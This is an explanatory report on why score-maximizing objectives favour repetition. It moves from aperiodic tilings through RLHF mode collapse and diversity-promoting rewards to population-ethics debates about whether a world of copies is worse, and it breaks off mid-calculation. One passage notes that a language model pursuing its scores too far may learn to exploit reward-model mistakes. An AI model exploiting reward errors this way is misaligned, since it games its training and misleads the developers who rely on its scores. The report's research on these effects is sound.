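Berger and his successors designed their tiles to prevent repetition. Mathematicians have also studied typical scores, which are not designed for that purpose, mostly for rows of cells. They allow windows of unlimited length, as long as the influence of cells shrinks with distance. This makes the question harder because the theorem about loops needs a finite window. As *On non-stability of one-dimensional non-periodic ground states* (2024) explains, only influences of unlimited range can force a row to be non-periodic.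 Cutting off all influence beyond a large enough distance makes a periodic row one of the best again, and the total change in the scores can be as small as one likes.

Periodic optima are typical when the influence of distant cells shrinks fast enough, for example by a constant factor with each further step. Contreras proved this in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit* (2013, published 2016) for a broad class of systems that includes such rows. Here "typical" means that an arbitrarily small adjustment can give any score a single periodic optimum, and that all scores close enough to the adjusted one also have a single periodic optimum.

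That still left open whether a score chosen at random would have a periodic optimum, because a set can be typical in Contreras's sense but still have a low probability. *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (Hao, Koval and Li, 2026) shows that, for rows of cells, there is a single way of drawing random adjustments that gives any starting score a unique periodic optimum with probability one. The same row also stays optimal under further small changes to the score.

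Both results depend on how fast the influence of distant cells fades. Contreras cites a theorem by Thierry Bousch that if this influence may fade arbitrarily slowly, the optimum for a typical score is not periodic, and every finite word occurs somewhere in it. An objective in which the far past matters almost as much as the recent past may therefore avoid the repetition, though one that depends on only a fixed number of past years can't. Limits on which rows are allowed can also matter. *Beta-shifts without typical periodic optimization* (2026) deals with one-dimensional systems that have such limits and in which periodic optima are not typical.

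Optima with long periods are more fragile than those with short ones. The survey *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (2017) quantifies this for the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, which shifts the number's binary digits by one place. If the optimum has a period N greater than 12, some change in the score of size at most 12/(N − 12) makes another arrangement better, where "size" means how steeply the change varies. For a period of 1,212, that is 0.01. A non-periodic optimum in this setting is even more fragile, because an arbitrarily small change can always make another arrangement better.

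### Robinson's tiles under a small bonus

Gonschorowski, Quas and Siefken (2019), in *Support stability of maximizing measures for shifts of finite type*, compared rows and planes by scoring every place that obeys a set of matching rules 0 and every place that violates them −1. In a row, the best arrangements still obey the rules after any sufficiently small change to the scores. On the plane, this fails for Robinson's tiles, where arbitrarily small changes can make the best arrangements contain violations.

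The survey by Miękisz explains how this can happen. Robinson's tilings contain arbitrarily long lines of tiles marked with arrows that all point the same way. Replacing them with tiles whose arrows point the opposite way creates mismatches only at the two ends of the line. Suppose those mismatches lower the score by 2 points altogether, and someone adds a bonus of a thousandth of a point for each arrow that points left. Reversing a line of 3,000 right-pointing arrows then gains 3 points and loses 2. With a smaller bonus, the line has to be longer. The result shows that the perfect tilings are no longer among the best worlds, but not that the new best worlds are periodic.

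A second dimension alone does not cause this instability. Oguri and Shinoda (2025), in *On the stability of the penalty function for the $\mathbb{Z}^2$-hard square shift*, studied a grid of zeros and ones in which no two ones may be neighbours. There, the best arrangements still obey the rule after any small enough change of score, because changing a 1 to a 0 repairs a violation locally and never creates a new one. But the rule also permits many periodic arrangements, including a grid of zeros, so its stability doesn't help anyone who wants a non-periodic world.

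Random errors do less damage to Robinson's tiles than a slight but systematic scoring bonus for one kind of tile. *On the Besicovitch-Stability of Noisy Random Tilings* (2021) shows that in a modified version of these tiles, errors in a small fraction ε of cells make the tiling differ from a perfect one in a fraction of cells on the order of ∛ε. One error in a million cells would disturb something like one cell in a hundred.

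Non-periodic optima can survive some restricted kinds of small change. *Stable quasicrystalline ground states* constructs two models whose optima do so, one of them as long as the changes respect all the symmetries of the grid and reach less than three cells. That restriction excludes a bonus for arrows that point left. Miękisz lists as an open problem whether any objective with windows of limited size has a unique non-periodic optimum that survives every sufficiently small change of limited range. Until someone finds such an objective, a designer who wants to rule out periodic worlds with matching rules alone has to get the scores exactly right.

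## Do the objectives used to train AI today show the same effect?

To some extent they do. Developers train most AI systems on sums or averages of separate scores, and giving one answer nearly every time often earns the highest average. Other causes also make the outputs of real systems alike, so it is harder to tell how much of the sameness comes from these objectives.

### One answer, one score

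Reinforcement learning usually maximises a local objective whose regions are time steps, since the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. The simplest version of the tiling proof doesn't apply here, because each action affects which states the system can reach later, but the argument about loops still does. If there are finitely many states and nothing happens by chance, at least one of the best long-run behaviours is a cycle of states that repeats forever.

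Language models are closer to the simple case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores each new answer separately, without considering what the language model has told other users. Each occasion on which somebody asks a given question is like another region to fill, and each possible answer is like a pattern that could fill it.

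If the model gives answer y with probability π(y), and that answer scores r(y), the expected score is

π(y₁) × r(y₁) + π(y₂) × r(y₂) + …

This is linear in the probabilities, just as the garden's value was linear in the pattern counts, so without another term all the probability goes to the best answer. Researchers call this concentration mode collapse, after the "mode", or most likely value, of a distribution. Many attribute it to too little exploration during training, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the objective.

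### The penalty for drifting

In practice, developers usually do add a further term. A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that pursues its scores too far may learn to exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the trained model gives, where π₀(y) is the starting probability of y. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer equally often, and positive otherwise. The objective is then

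J(π) = expected score − β × KL(π, π₀).

To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second part is highest when π equals π\*. So at the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula using calculus.

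If two answers start with equal probabilities and score 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is exp(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1, and the better answer gets about 73 per cent of the probability. When β is 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and the better answer gets 99.995 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings lead to collapse by design. Both conclusions follow from the same formula. With β at 0.01, the worse answer keeps some probability, but it appears only about once in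 22,000 responses, so hardly any user would see it.

The effect is different when solutions earn equal rewards. Developers often give 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so all correct solutions score the same. The exponential factors then cancel, and the ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions stays as it was in the starting model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that weakening the penalty does not change this ratio. If the starting model gave one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the optimal model does too.

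The penalty is only partly a preference for variety. It is equivalent to two bonuses, one for spreading probability over many answers and one for favoring answers that were already likely under the starting model. If the starting model gives one answer much higher probability than the others, the second bonus works against the first.

At the optimum, the model gives each answer to a question a fixed probability and samples independently each time someone asks. This is a small example of tailcalled's second claim, a tiling of samples from a distribution. With the 73 per cent split, two people who ask the same question get the same answer about 61 per cent of the time.

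### How similar are the answers?

In an early test, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a small language model that summarised Reddit posts. One was trained only to imitate example summaries. The other had the same training followed by RLHF, with β set to 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, but a third measure, which checks whether summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

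Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries of different posts only slightly less varied. This fits the theory, since the best summary depends on the post, just as the best plant depended on whether a bed was in the shade. In theory, a stronger penalty should also pull the model back towards its more varied starting point, but Kirk and colleagues found that it made summaries of the same post even less varied. The formula describes the best possible model for a given objective, and real training may not reach it.

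Two years later, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) published a much larger study, *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the Qwen family produced the same sentence word for word.

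The penalised optimum can't by itself explain why different models agree, because each model has its own starting point and its own scores. The optima would be similar only if these were similar too, which may be the case because developers use much the same data. Jiang and colleagues don't establish why the models agree.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the study with 15 newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the same average similarity between answers from the same model, 0.805, but disputed what it means. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, whoever writes them, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request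 with different ideas. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

They also used a language model to sort answers by idea. Asked for a metaphor about time, the 15 models compared it to a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. The other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. The penalised optimum can also have one large share and many small ones. But the models may simply be reproducing a human habit. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people do so when given the same request. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

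Even a perfect measurement of how repetitive a chatbot's answers are would not be evidence about what a very capable agent would build. A chatbot that chooses the metaphor "river" four times out of five has learnt a way of answering, which doesn't mean that it ranks possible worlds or would try to bring one about. Its training scores the text of its answers, not the number of copies of anything in the universe. For the same reason, a chatbot that used varied metaphors would not be evidence that an agent whose objective really was a sum over regions would be safe from repeating one pattern.

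### Raters who prefer the familiar

The sameness may come partly from the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favour familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same score for correctness. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer counts as more typical if a language model without any feedback training assigns its text a higher probability.

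*Verbalized Sampling* represents the score as true quality plus α × log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias. In the data, α came out at 0.57 with one language model as the judge of typicality and 0.65 with another. If we put this score into the formula for the penalised optimum, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

For equally good answers, only the first factor matters. If α is four times as large as β, then γ is 5, and a starting split of 60 to 40 becomes 88 to 12. Without typicality bias, the penalised objective would keep the split at 60 to 40, so the bias can explain why variety shrinks even among equally good answers. A weaker penalty also magnifies the effect of the raters' bias.

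Reward models also introduce errors. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. Some drop is expected, because removing the clearly good and clearly bad answers leaves only the hard cases. But if a reward model wrongly scores one of two equally good answers 0.1 higher, the error changes the optimum just as a real difference would.

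Other explanations concern the training process. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety after each stage of training and found that imitating examples and learning from rewards affect it differently. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributes the collapse to the rule that adjusts the model after each reward. It proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. It argues that a system trained this way would not collapse onto one action, even if that action earned 100 points and the alternative only 10. If that is right, a system trained on a local objective need not reach that objective's maximum.

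### Scoring several answers together

Much of the variety seems to survive training, because a different request can bring it back. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer. This raised the measured variety of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its previous level. Human raters' scores for pairs of jokes also rose from 1.83 to 3.01, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

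The probabilities may not matter much, though. Just asking for several jokes gave 2.93, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the new method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. Most of the added variety probably comes from asking for a list. Five identical jokes make a bad list, so a model that has learnt to write good lists would tend to vary them.

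Rewording the request has a more limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be sorted, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Developers can also build a preference for variety into training by scoring several answers together. Suppose a user sees two answers at a time. Answer A scores 1.0, answer B scores 0.9, and a pair gets a bonus of 0.3 if its answers differ. Two As then score 2.0, and one of each scores 2.2. A model that draws the two answers independently does best by giving A two thirds of the time, but it averages only about 2.07 because it sometimes draws the same answer twice. A model that chooses the pair as a whole gets 2.2 every time,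 but it gives every user the same pair, so the repeated unit is now the pair instead of the single answer.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for an answer by the model's current probability of giving it. Rare good answers then get a higher reward than common ones, and the model ends up giving each answer with a probability proportional to its original reward. For two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the probabilities are about 53 and 47 per cent. At that point the divided reward is 1.9 for both, so shifting probability toward either one brings no gain. Because the reward for an answer depends on how often the model gives it, the objective is no longer local.

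GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty but raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, until all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. If one correct solution starts out 99 times rarer than another, it needs a bonus of β × log 99, or about 0.46 when β is 0.1. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

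According to *PRISM* (2026), other recent methods reward rare outcomes, add a bonus for differences in wording or meaning, or encourage the model to try things it has seldom tried. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier attempts. One team added two measures of textual similarity to the reward so that a model searching for weaknesses in other models would find more kinds of weakness. Another replaced the usual penalty with a different one, which made the outputs more varied, but the model did what people wanted somewhat less well.

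### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

Similar problems arise when a system acts over many time steps. Suppose we want a robot to spend half its time in each of two rooms. If each room gives a fixed reward per step, the robot gets the most reward by staying in the room with the higher one. If the rewards are equal, every way of dividing its time gives the same total, so the robot has no incentive to divide it evenly.

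*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies a broad class of such goals, in which the quantity to minimise is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of how often the system visits each state. In general, no fixed per-step reward can express these goals. The paper instead treats the problem as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other chooses how to act. In the example, the first player would lower the reward for whichever room the robot had been overusing, until its time evened out. At each stage the robot maximises an ordinary sum of rewards, but those rewards change in response to its overall behaviour.

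*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. According to Bowling and colleagues, the paper considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for acting in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length.

Some sets of acceptable policies can't be singled out by a per-step reward. For example, a robot passes through two corridors in turn, again and again, and should keep to the same side in both, whether left or right. The reward would have to make left-left and right-right both score higher than left-right and right-left. Together, the two acceptable policies use each of the four rewards (left and right in each corridor) once per round, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have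 equal totals, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The neighbour's marks for her two flower beds couldn't be written as a sum for the same reason.

Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one. When no reward can, a developer could give the system more memory. If the robot's state in the second corridor includes the side it took in the first, the reward can depend on both choices, much as a wider window takes in more than one cell. The developer could also use several rewards without adding them together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can pick out any set of policies in which each policy always chooses the same action in a given state, such as the two acceptable policies in the corridors.

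## Is a world of copies of the best pattern a worse world?

Rewards that respond to a system's overall behaviour take more work to design than a plain sum, and the work is worthwhile only if repetition makes a world worse. The tiling proof shows which world has the highest total for a given local score, but people can still disagree about whether that world is the best one. This disagreement belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different people in them.

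### Variety and Homogeneity

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that the philosopher William MacAskill developed from work with Christian Tarsney, compares two possible worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, the best only modestly better than the worst. The people differ enormously in body, personality, talents and interests, and few are much like anyone else. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, living the same life. If we treat each life as a region whose local score is its welfare (how good the life is for the person living it), Homogeneity is a tiling.

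MacAskill thinks Variety is better. This judgement is stronger than his general principle, the Value of Variety, which holds that a wide range of excellent lives is better than the same excellent life for everyone, other things being equal. Other things aren't equal here, because everyone in Homogeneity is as well off as the luckiest person in Variety. Anyone who prefers Variety must therefore think variety is worth some loss of welfare.

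### Pareto and Anonymity

Suppose Variety has three people, with welfare of 90, 95 and 100, so Homogeneity has three people at 100. Homogeneity then has the higher total (300 against 285) and the higher average (100 against 95). As Forethought's newsletter version of *The Saturation View* notes, Homogeneity also ranks higher under egalitarian theories, because it is perfectly equal. It ranks higher under critical-level theories too, which subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding.

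MacAskill derives this preference from two principles that are part of nearly all theories of population ethics. Under Pareto, when two worlds contain the same people, one is better than the other if someone is better off in it and everyone else is at least as well off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are.

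Suppose we raise the welfare of all three people in Variety to 100 but keep their different characters and careers. By Pareto, this improved world is better than Variety. Homogeneity also has three people at 100, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the improved world. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

This argument doesn't involve adding up, so it also applies to global objectives, such as average welfare when the population can change in size, as long as they satisfy the two principles. The judge who scored a garden by its worst bed also preferred all tulips. Replacing the sum with another objective is therefore not enough to avoid a preference for copies.

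Anonymity is the principle that a defender of Variety has to give up. She can accept that raising everyone to 100 improves Variety, but deny that three copies at 100 are as good as three very different people at 100. Part of Anonymity's appeal is that it stops a planner from caring more about a duke than about a dairymaid, but the weaker principle that it doesn't matter which person leads which life also rules out this favouritism. If the duke and the dairymaid exchange lives in every detail, the world contains the same lives and is just as varied, so a preference for variety is compatible with the weaker principle.

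MacAskill calls the assumption that only welfare levels matter "formal welfarism". He rejects it but thinks he can keep the spirit of welfarism, because the value of a world can still depend entirely on facts about beings with welfare if those facts include what their lives are like as well as how good they are.

### When copying becomes cheap

No society has yet had to decide whether uniformity is bad in itself. According to Forethought's draft, institutions that tried to enforce uniformity have tended to also reduce welfare, so people could condemn the results for that reason alone.

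Digital minds could change this, if computers can run minds that have welfare. Their makers could search many designs for the mind that gets the most welfare out of each unit of resources, then run perfect copies of it in enormous numbers. Under a theory that counts only welfare levels, this is essentially the best use of fixed resources. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem, where a monoculture is a world made almost entirely of copies of one kind of life or experience. Copying would also save the resources needed to develop new minds, so even a planner who cared a little about variety might decide that it wasn't worth the extra resources.

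A commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubts that the copies would be as well off as the original. The best-off person in Variety has friends, but none of those friends exist in Homogeneity, so every copy's relationships would be fake. Homogeneity would then resemble the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people convincing but illusory experiences. If welfare depends on having real friends, or on actually getting what one wants, the copies are much worse off than the people in Variety. The commenter suggests that people dislike Homogeneity for this reason rather than because they value variety for its own sake.

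A planner could avoid the deception by copying whole communities or planets, so that every copy of a person has real friends. A universe of identical planets then seems less bleak compared with a universe of varied ones. Another commenter raises a similar doubt about single lives. Even if the repeated life included friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship and art, the copied world would lack more lopsided lives, such as that of an artist who lives like a monk and makes only one kind of painting. But the commenter suspects that the objection to monoculture weakens as the repeated life gets richer.

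### A moment that nobody lives

MacAskill first argues for the value of variety by imagining a moment of love or insight so good that people would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. A second kind of moment takes the same resources to create and is very slightly better. A planner who wants the highest total therefore fills the world with the second kind, and nobody ever experiences the first, which MacAskill regards as a tremendous loss.

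The example is persuasive partly because avoiding the loss would lower the total so little. If the two moments score 99.9 and 100, replacing one copy of the better moment with the other lowers the total by only 0.1. A reader can agree that the 99.9 moment should happen once without agreeing that nearly everyone should give up some welfare, as the move from Homogeneity to Variety requires.

In a comment on MacAskill's forum summary of *The Saturation View* (2026), JKM imagines two tortures, one slightly worse than the other, and would rather have the milder one repeated forever than have the two alternate. JKM concludes that people like variety because they have usually found it pleasant. But the alternation also contains more suffering, which is enough to explain the choice. A fairer test would compare different tortures that are equally bad. MacAskill's intuition is that a diverse hell is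 worse than a uniform one, though he finds this less clear than the case of good lives. If variety makes good things better but doesn't make bad things worse, those who defend the value of variety need to explain why.

### Statues, explorers and libraries

MacAskill also argues that some things have special value because they exist, or happen, for the first time. The original of Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and each further replica seems to add less. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. MacAskill argues that if this holds for statues and achievements, it may also hold for lives and experiences. He also thinks that someone who believes only welfare matters could use the value of variety to explain the special value of the *David*, since the statue made a new kind of experience possible.

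These examples involve more than novelty. The first people to reach the pole did something harder than those who followed, who knew it could be done. A replica of the *David* may add little for someone who has seen the original but a great deal for someone who never will. JKM offers a case without these complications, in which a polar bear in the distant Arctic walks a route no polar bear has walked before. According to JKM, the novelty of the walk has no value if the walk is no better for the bear than its usual one.

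The idea that a good world should contain many kinds of thing is much older. Thomas Aquinas accepted that an angel is better than a stone, but denied that two angels must therefore be better than an angel and a stone. In this report's terms, he denied that the best pattern for one region must also be the best way to fill two. Historians of philosophy call a related idea the principle of plenitude and trace it back to Plato. In its strict form, the principle is that everything that can exist does exist. MacAskill invokes a version in which a perfectly good and powerful God would create many worthwhile forms of life, not just the best one.

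Leibniz used this idea to explain why God allows evil. His opponent Pierre Bayle had argued that a God with the greatest love of virtue would have made a world without vice. Leibniz replied that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one, and that a world containing only rational creatures would have less good in it. He thought that having a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil in a library would be a kind of poverty, and that Midas was less rich when he had only gold. In the Church Times article *This could be the best of all possible worlds* (2016), the Leibniz scholar Lloyd Strickland gives a version of the library example in which someone with a fixed budget must decide whether to spend all of it on copies of the best book ever written.

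A library is a doubtful model for a universe because lives, unlike books, don't exist for a reader to go through one after another. Someone who has finished one copy of Virgil gets little from a second, but people in each of a thousand towns without books might be glad of one. Strickland explains that Leibniz also valued variety because he believed each created thing contains some of God's essence, so a more varied world multiplies that essence. Without this theology, the library example shows mainly that variety is useful to someone who can enjoy it.

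### Living every life in turn

MacAskill tries to supply such a person in one of his arguments. Suppose you could live for a very long time and choose everything that happens to you. You could relive the best possible experience endlessly, without ever getting bored, or have a wide range of wonderful ones. He expects most people would choose the range.

MacAskill extends the point from one life to many with the "impartial observer" argument, which he credits to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare and used in his book *What We Owe the Future*. In this argument, you judge a world by how good it would be for you to live through every life in it. If that long combined life would be better with variety, so would the world. MacAskill claims only that the comparison should carry some weight, not that trade-offs between lives must be exactly the same as trade-offs within a life.

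What this principle recommends depends on what people want within a single life. If the value of a long life is the sum of the values of its parts, the principle reduces to the plain total and so recommends copies. Suppose instead that a great novel is worth 10 to someone on the first reading and only 4 on the second. The combined life is then worth 14 if two people read the same novel and 20 if they read different, equally great ones.

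The same reasoning favours sameness where people value constancy. Someone might prefer to keep one religion for life instead of changing halfway. The principle then implies that, other things being equal, a world is better if two strangers share a religion than if they have different ones. This seems odd, because constancy gets much of its value from memories and commitments that connect a person's earlier and later years, and the two strangers have no such connection.

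But a preference for novelty may depend on such connections too. The second reading is worth less because the reader remembers the first, whereas two strangers with the same novel are both reading it for the first time. Suppose, then, that the observer is more like them and forgets each life before the next begins. Repeating some pleasures now seems harmless. An excellent breakfast is no worse if you had the same one yesterday but have forgotten it. But a composer who wrote a symphony, forgot it and wrote it again would probably feel, on finding out, that the second effort had been wasted. The thought experiment therefore gives some support to variety in what people create and discover, but much less to variety in every pleasant experience.

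### Is variety only a means?

Perhaps people value variety because it is useful. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen's argument that moral diversity is useful in this way. When people care intensely about different things, society can pursue many goals at once, from curing cancer to helping the homeless. Some people also develop unusual moral ideas, and a few of these may turn out to be advances.

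Boredom is similarly useful to an individual because it pushes her to look for something better. But an ideally efficient agent would search only for as long as it expected the benefits to outweigh the effort. A machine built to make paperclips would put effort into finding better methods at first, then less and less as the improvements got smaller, and would use the best method it had found for the rest of its existence. So if variety is valuable only as a way of exploring, it loses its value once the search is over, as it is in Homogeneity, where the best life is already known.

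People get bored of doing the same thing forever, even when they have nothing better to find. Evolution may have given them this boredom because exploring helped their ancestors, but they can still value novelty for its own sake. In the same way, people enjoy food because eating kept their ancestors alive, yet they enjoy a good meal for its own sake. The sceptic can reply that this reaction formed where variety nearly always helped, so it is unreliable in a case where, by stipulation, variety helps nobody.

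Moral uncertainty offers another explanation. We may be wrong about which lives are best, and a varied future is more likely to contain at least some of what is valuable. Suppose there is an even chance that pattern A is worth 10 and B nothing, and an even chance of the reverse. A world of As, a world of Bs and any mixture of the two all have an expected value of 5 per region. An even mixture is certain to average 5 per region, whereas a uniform world gets either 10 or 0. So uncertainty favours variety here only if the planner also dislikes risk, as a commenter on Forethought's newsletter states explicitly. This reason for variety would also disappear if the planner learnt which pattern was better.

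MacAskill grants that variety is often useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after accounting for both. That doesn't show that his intuition comes from something else. Paolo Lammens, another commenter on MacAskill's forum summary, suspects that nobody can really account for these things. According to Lammens, people who imagine Homogeneity imagine being bored in it, although the stated welfare of its inhabitants already allows for any boredom, so they count the value of variety twice.

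Lammens makes a good case for distrusting the intuition in favour of Variety. But if people really can't imagine endless repetition without boredom, their intuitions about Homogeneity are poor evidence for either side, and any theory would need other support. MacAskill offers some, arguing that giving value to variety helps with other long-standing problems in population ethics.

### Better for whom?

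The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's life better. The planner could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but this benefits no one in it. Thornley cites Nick Bostrom's view in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

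The objection assumes that the same people could live in both worlds. If the people in Variety differ so much from the copies that they are separate individuals, nobody loses welfare when we choose Variety over Homogeneity, because the copies never exist. Pareto then doesn't apply, and the case for Homogeneity again needs Anonymity, which a defender of Variety rejects. But Thornley can easily choose an example in which the people are the same in both worlds and only their experiences differ.

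*The Reified Referent*, a forum post that develops his objection, describes such an example. Two people live in sealed rooms and never learn of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. The meal and the massage are equally good, so neither person has reason to prefer either world, yet a theory that values variety ranks the first world higher. MacAskill's version of the Pareto principle allows that ranking, because it applies only when someone is better off. The example counts against the theory only if we also accept that two worlds are equally good when they are equally good for everyone in them.

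MacAskill replies to Thornley, in a passage the post quotes, that the claim about Variety is "about the pattern of value in the world", not about how well off each person is. He adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value that art, knowledge or nature has apart from its effect on welfare. This argument will persuade people who believe in such values. *The Reified Referent* accepts that consequence and treats truth and biodiversity as valuable only for what they do for beings with feelings. It suggests that anyone who thinks otherwise is imagining a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

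The post concedes that nobody experiences a world's total welfare, just as nobody experiences its variety, but replies that the total counts only what people really feel. A commenter objects that adding up is itself a choice of method. Suppose two people have welfare of 2 and 10 in one world and 6 each in another. The post argues that equality differs from variety because switching between these worlds at least changes something for someone. It does, but one person gains 4 and the other loses 4, and neither experiences the comparison we have to make to decide which world is better. If we may make that comparison for equality, the fact that nobody feels the variety isn't enough by itself to rule variety out.

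MacAskill also answers Thornley by returning to the case of a single life. If you choose many wonderful experiences over one repeated endlessly, some of your moments are less good than they could have been. But we don't think the person you are at one of those moments has a serious complaint, because your life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people matter as little as utilitarians often claim, a person in Variety has no serious complaint either. The weakness of this reply is that a life belongs to someone who can want it to be varied, whereas a universe doesn't. Thornley's objection therefore still has force for people who think the boundaries between persons matter.

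Other critics argue that repetition doesn't make an experience any less good or bad for the person who has it. One critic imagines having a wonderful experience, then hearing that a clone had the same one last week, and says the news wouldn't make it any less good. Tobias Häberli, in a comment on MacAskill's forum summary, says torture is just as bad for the victim even if others have gone through something similar. The dispute is then about separability, the principle that parts of the world that are the same in two options don't affect which option is better. MacAskill can accept the critics' claim and say only that a repeated experience makes less difference to the value of the world. But he then needs to explain why a planner should give up some of what is good for people to get a world that is better in this other sense.

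## Does a preference for variation escape the repetition?

Someone who thinks a world of copies is worse could add a preference for variety to the objective. But tailcalled's second claim is that the best world would then probably still be a tiling, made of samples from some distribution of patterns. Whether this is right depends partly on whether the objective rewards variety inside each region, within blocks of several regions, or across the whole world.

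### Variety inside each region

Suppose the gardener prefers beds that mix tulips and lettuce, and gives a mixed bed 7 points, a tulip bed 5 and a lettuce bed 3. Her score for each bed still doesn't depend on the other beds, so the tiling proof still applies. The best garden repeats the same mixed bed six times, for a total of 42 points, even though each bed is more varied than before.

If the regions are persons and the score rewards lives full of different experiences, the best world likewise repeats one very eventful life. This might happen even without a planner. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), his follow-up to the draft, imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all settle on the same best life or the same few experiences. Each could love variety within her own life. If they also valued variety in the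 world, they might prefer for different groups to live very differently. But a preference for variety in the world is about the whole population, and no sum of scores for separate lives can express it.

### Variety within blocks

The gardener's neighbour scores beds in pairs, and her highest score, 10, goes to a pair with one tulip bed and one lettuce bed. If she scores a six-bed garden as three separate pairs, the best garden has three mixed pairs and a total score of 30. Her objective is global if the regions are single beds but local if they are pairs, so maximising it repeats the best pair across the garden.

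Blocks can be much larger than this. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up points out that if good relationships need some difference between the people in them, a planner has to copy whole communities instead of single people. The reader thinks many copies of an improved Earth would not obviously be worse than a more pluralistic world. But a planner who adds up the blocks' separate scores has no reason to make any two blocks different, however large they are.

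### The square root of the count

To reward variety across the whole world, the designer has to give up an objective that is linear in the pattern counts. One simple way is to take the square root of each count, so that later copies add less than earlier ones. With three patterns, the objective is

U = q₁ × √N₁ + q₂ × √N₂ + q₃ × √N₃,

where N₁ is the number of regions with the first pattern and q₁ is its quality, the worth of a single copy. Suppose patterns A, B and C have qualities of 10, 9 and 5, and the world has 206 regions. The best counts are 100, 81 and 25, which give

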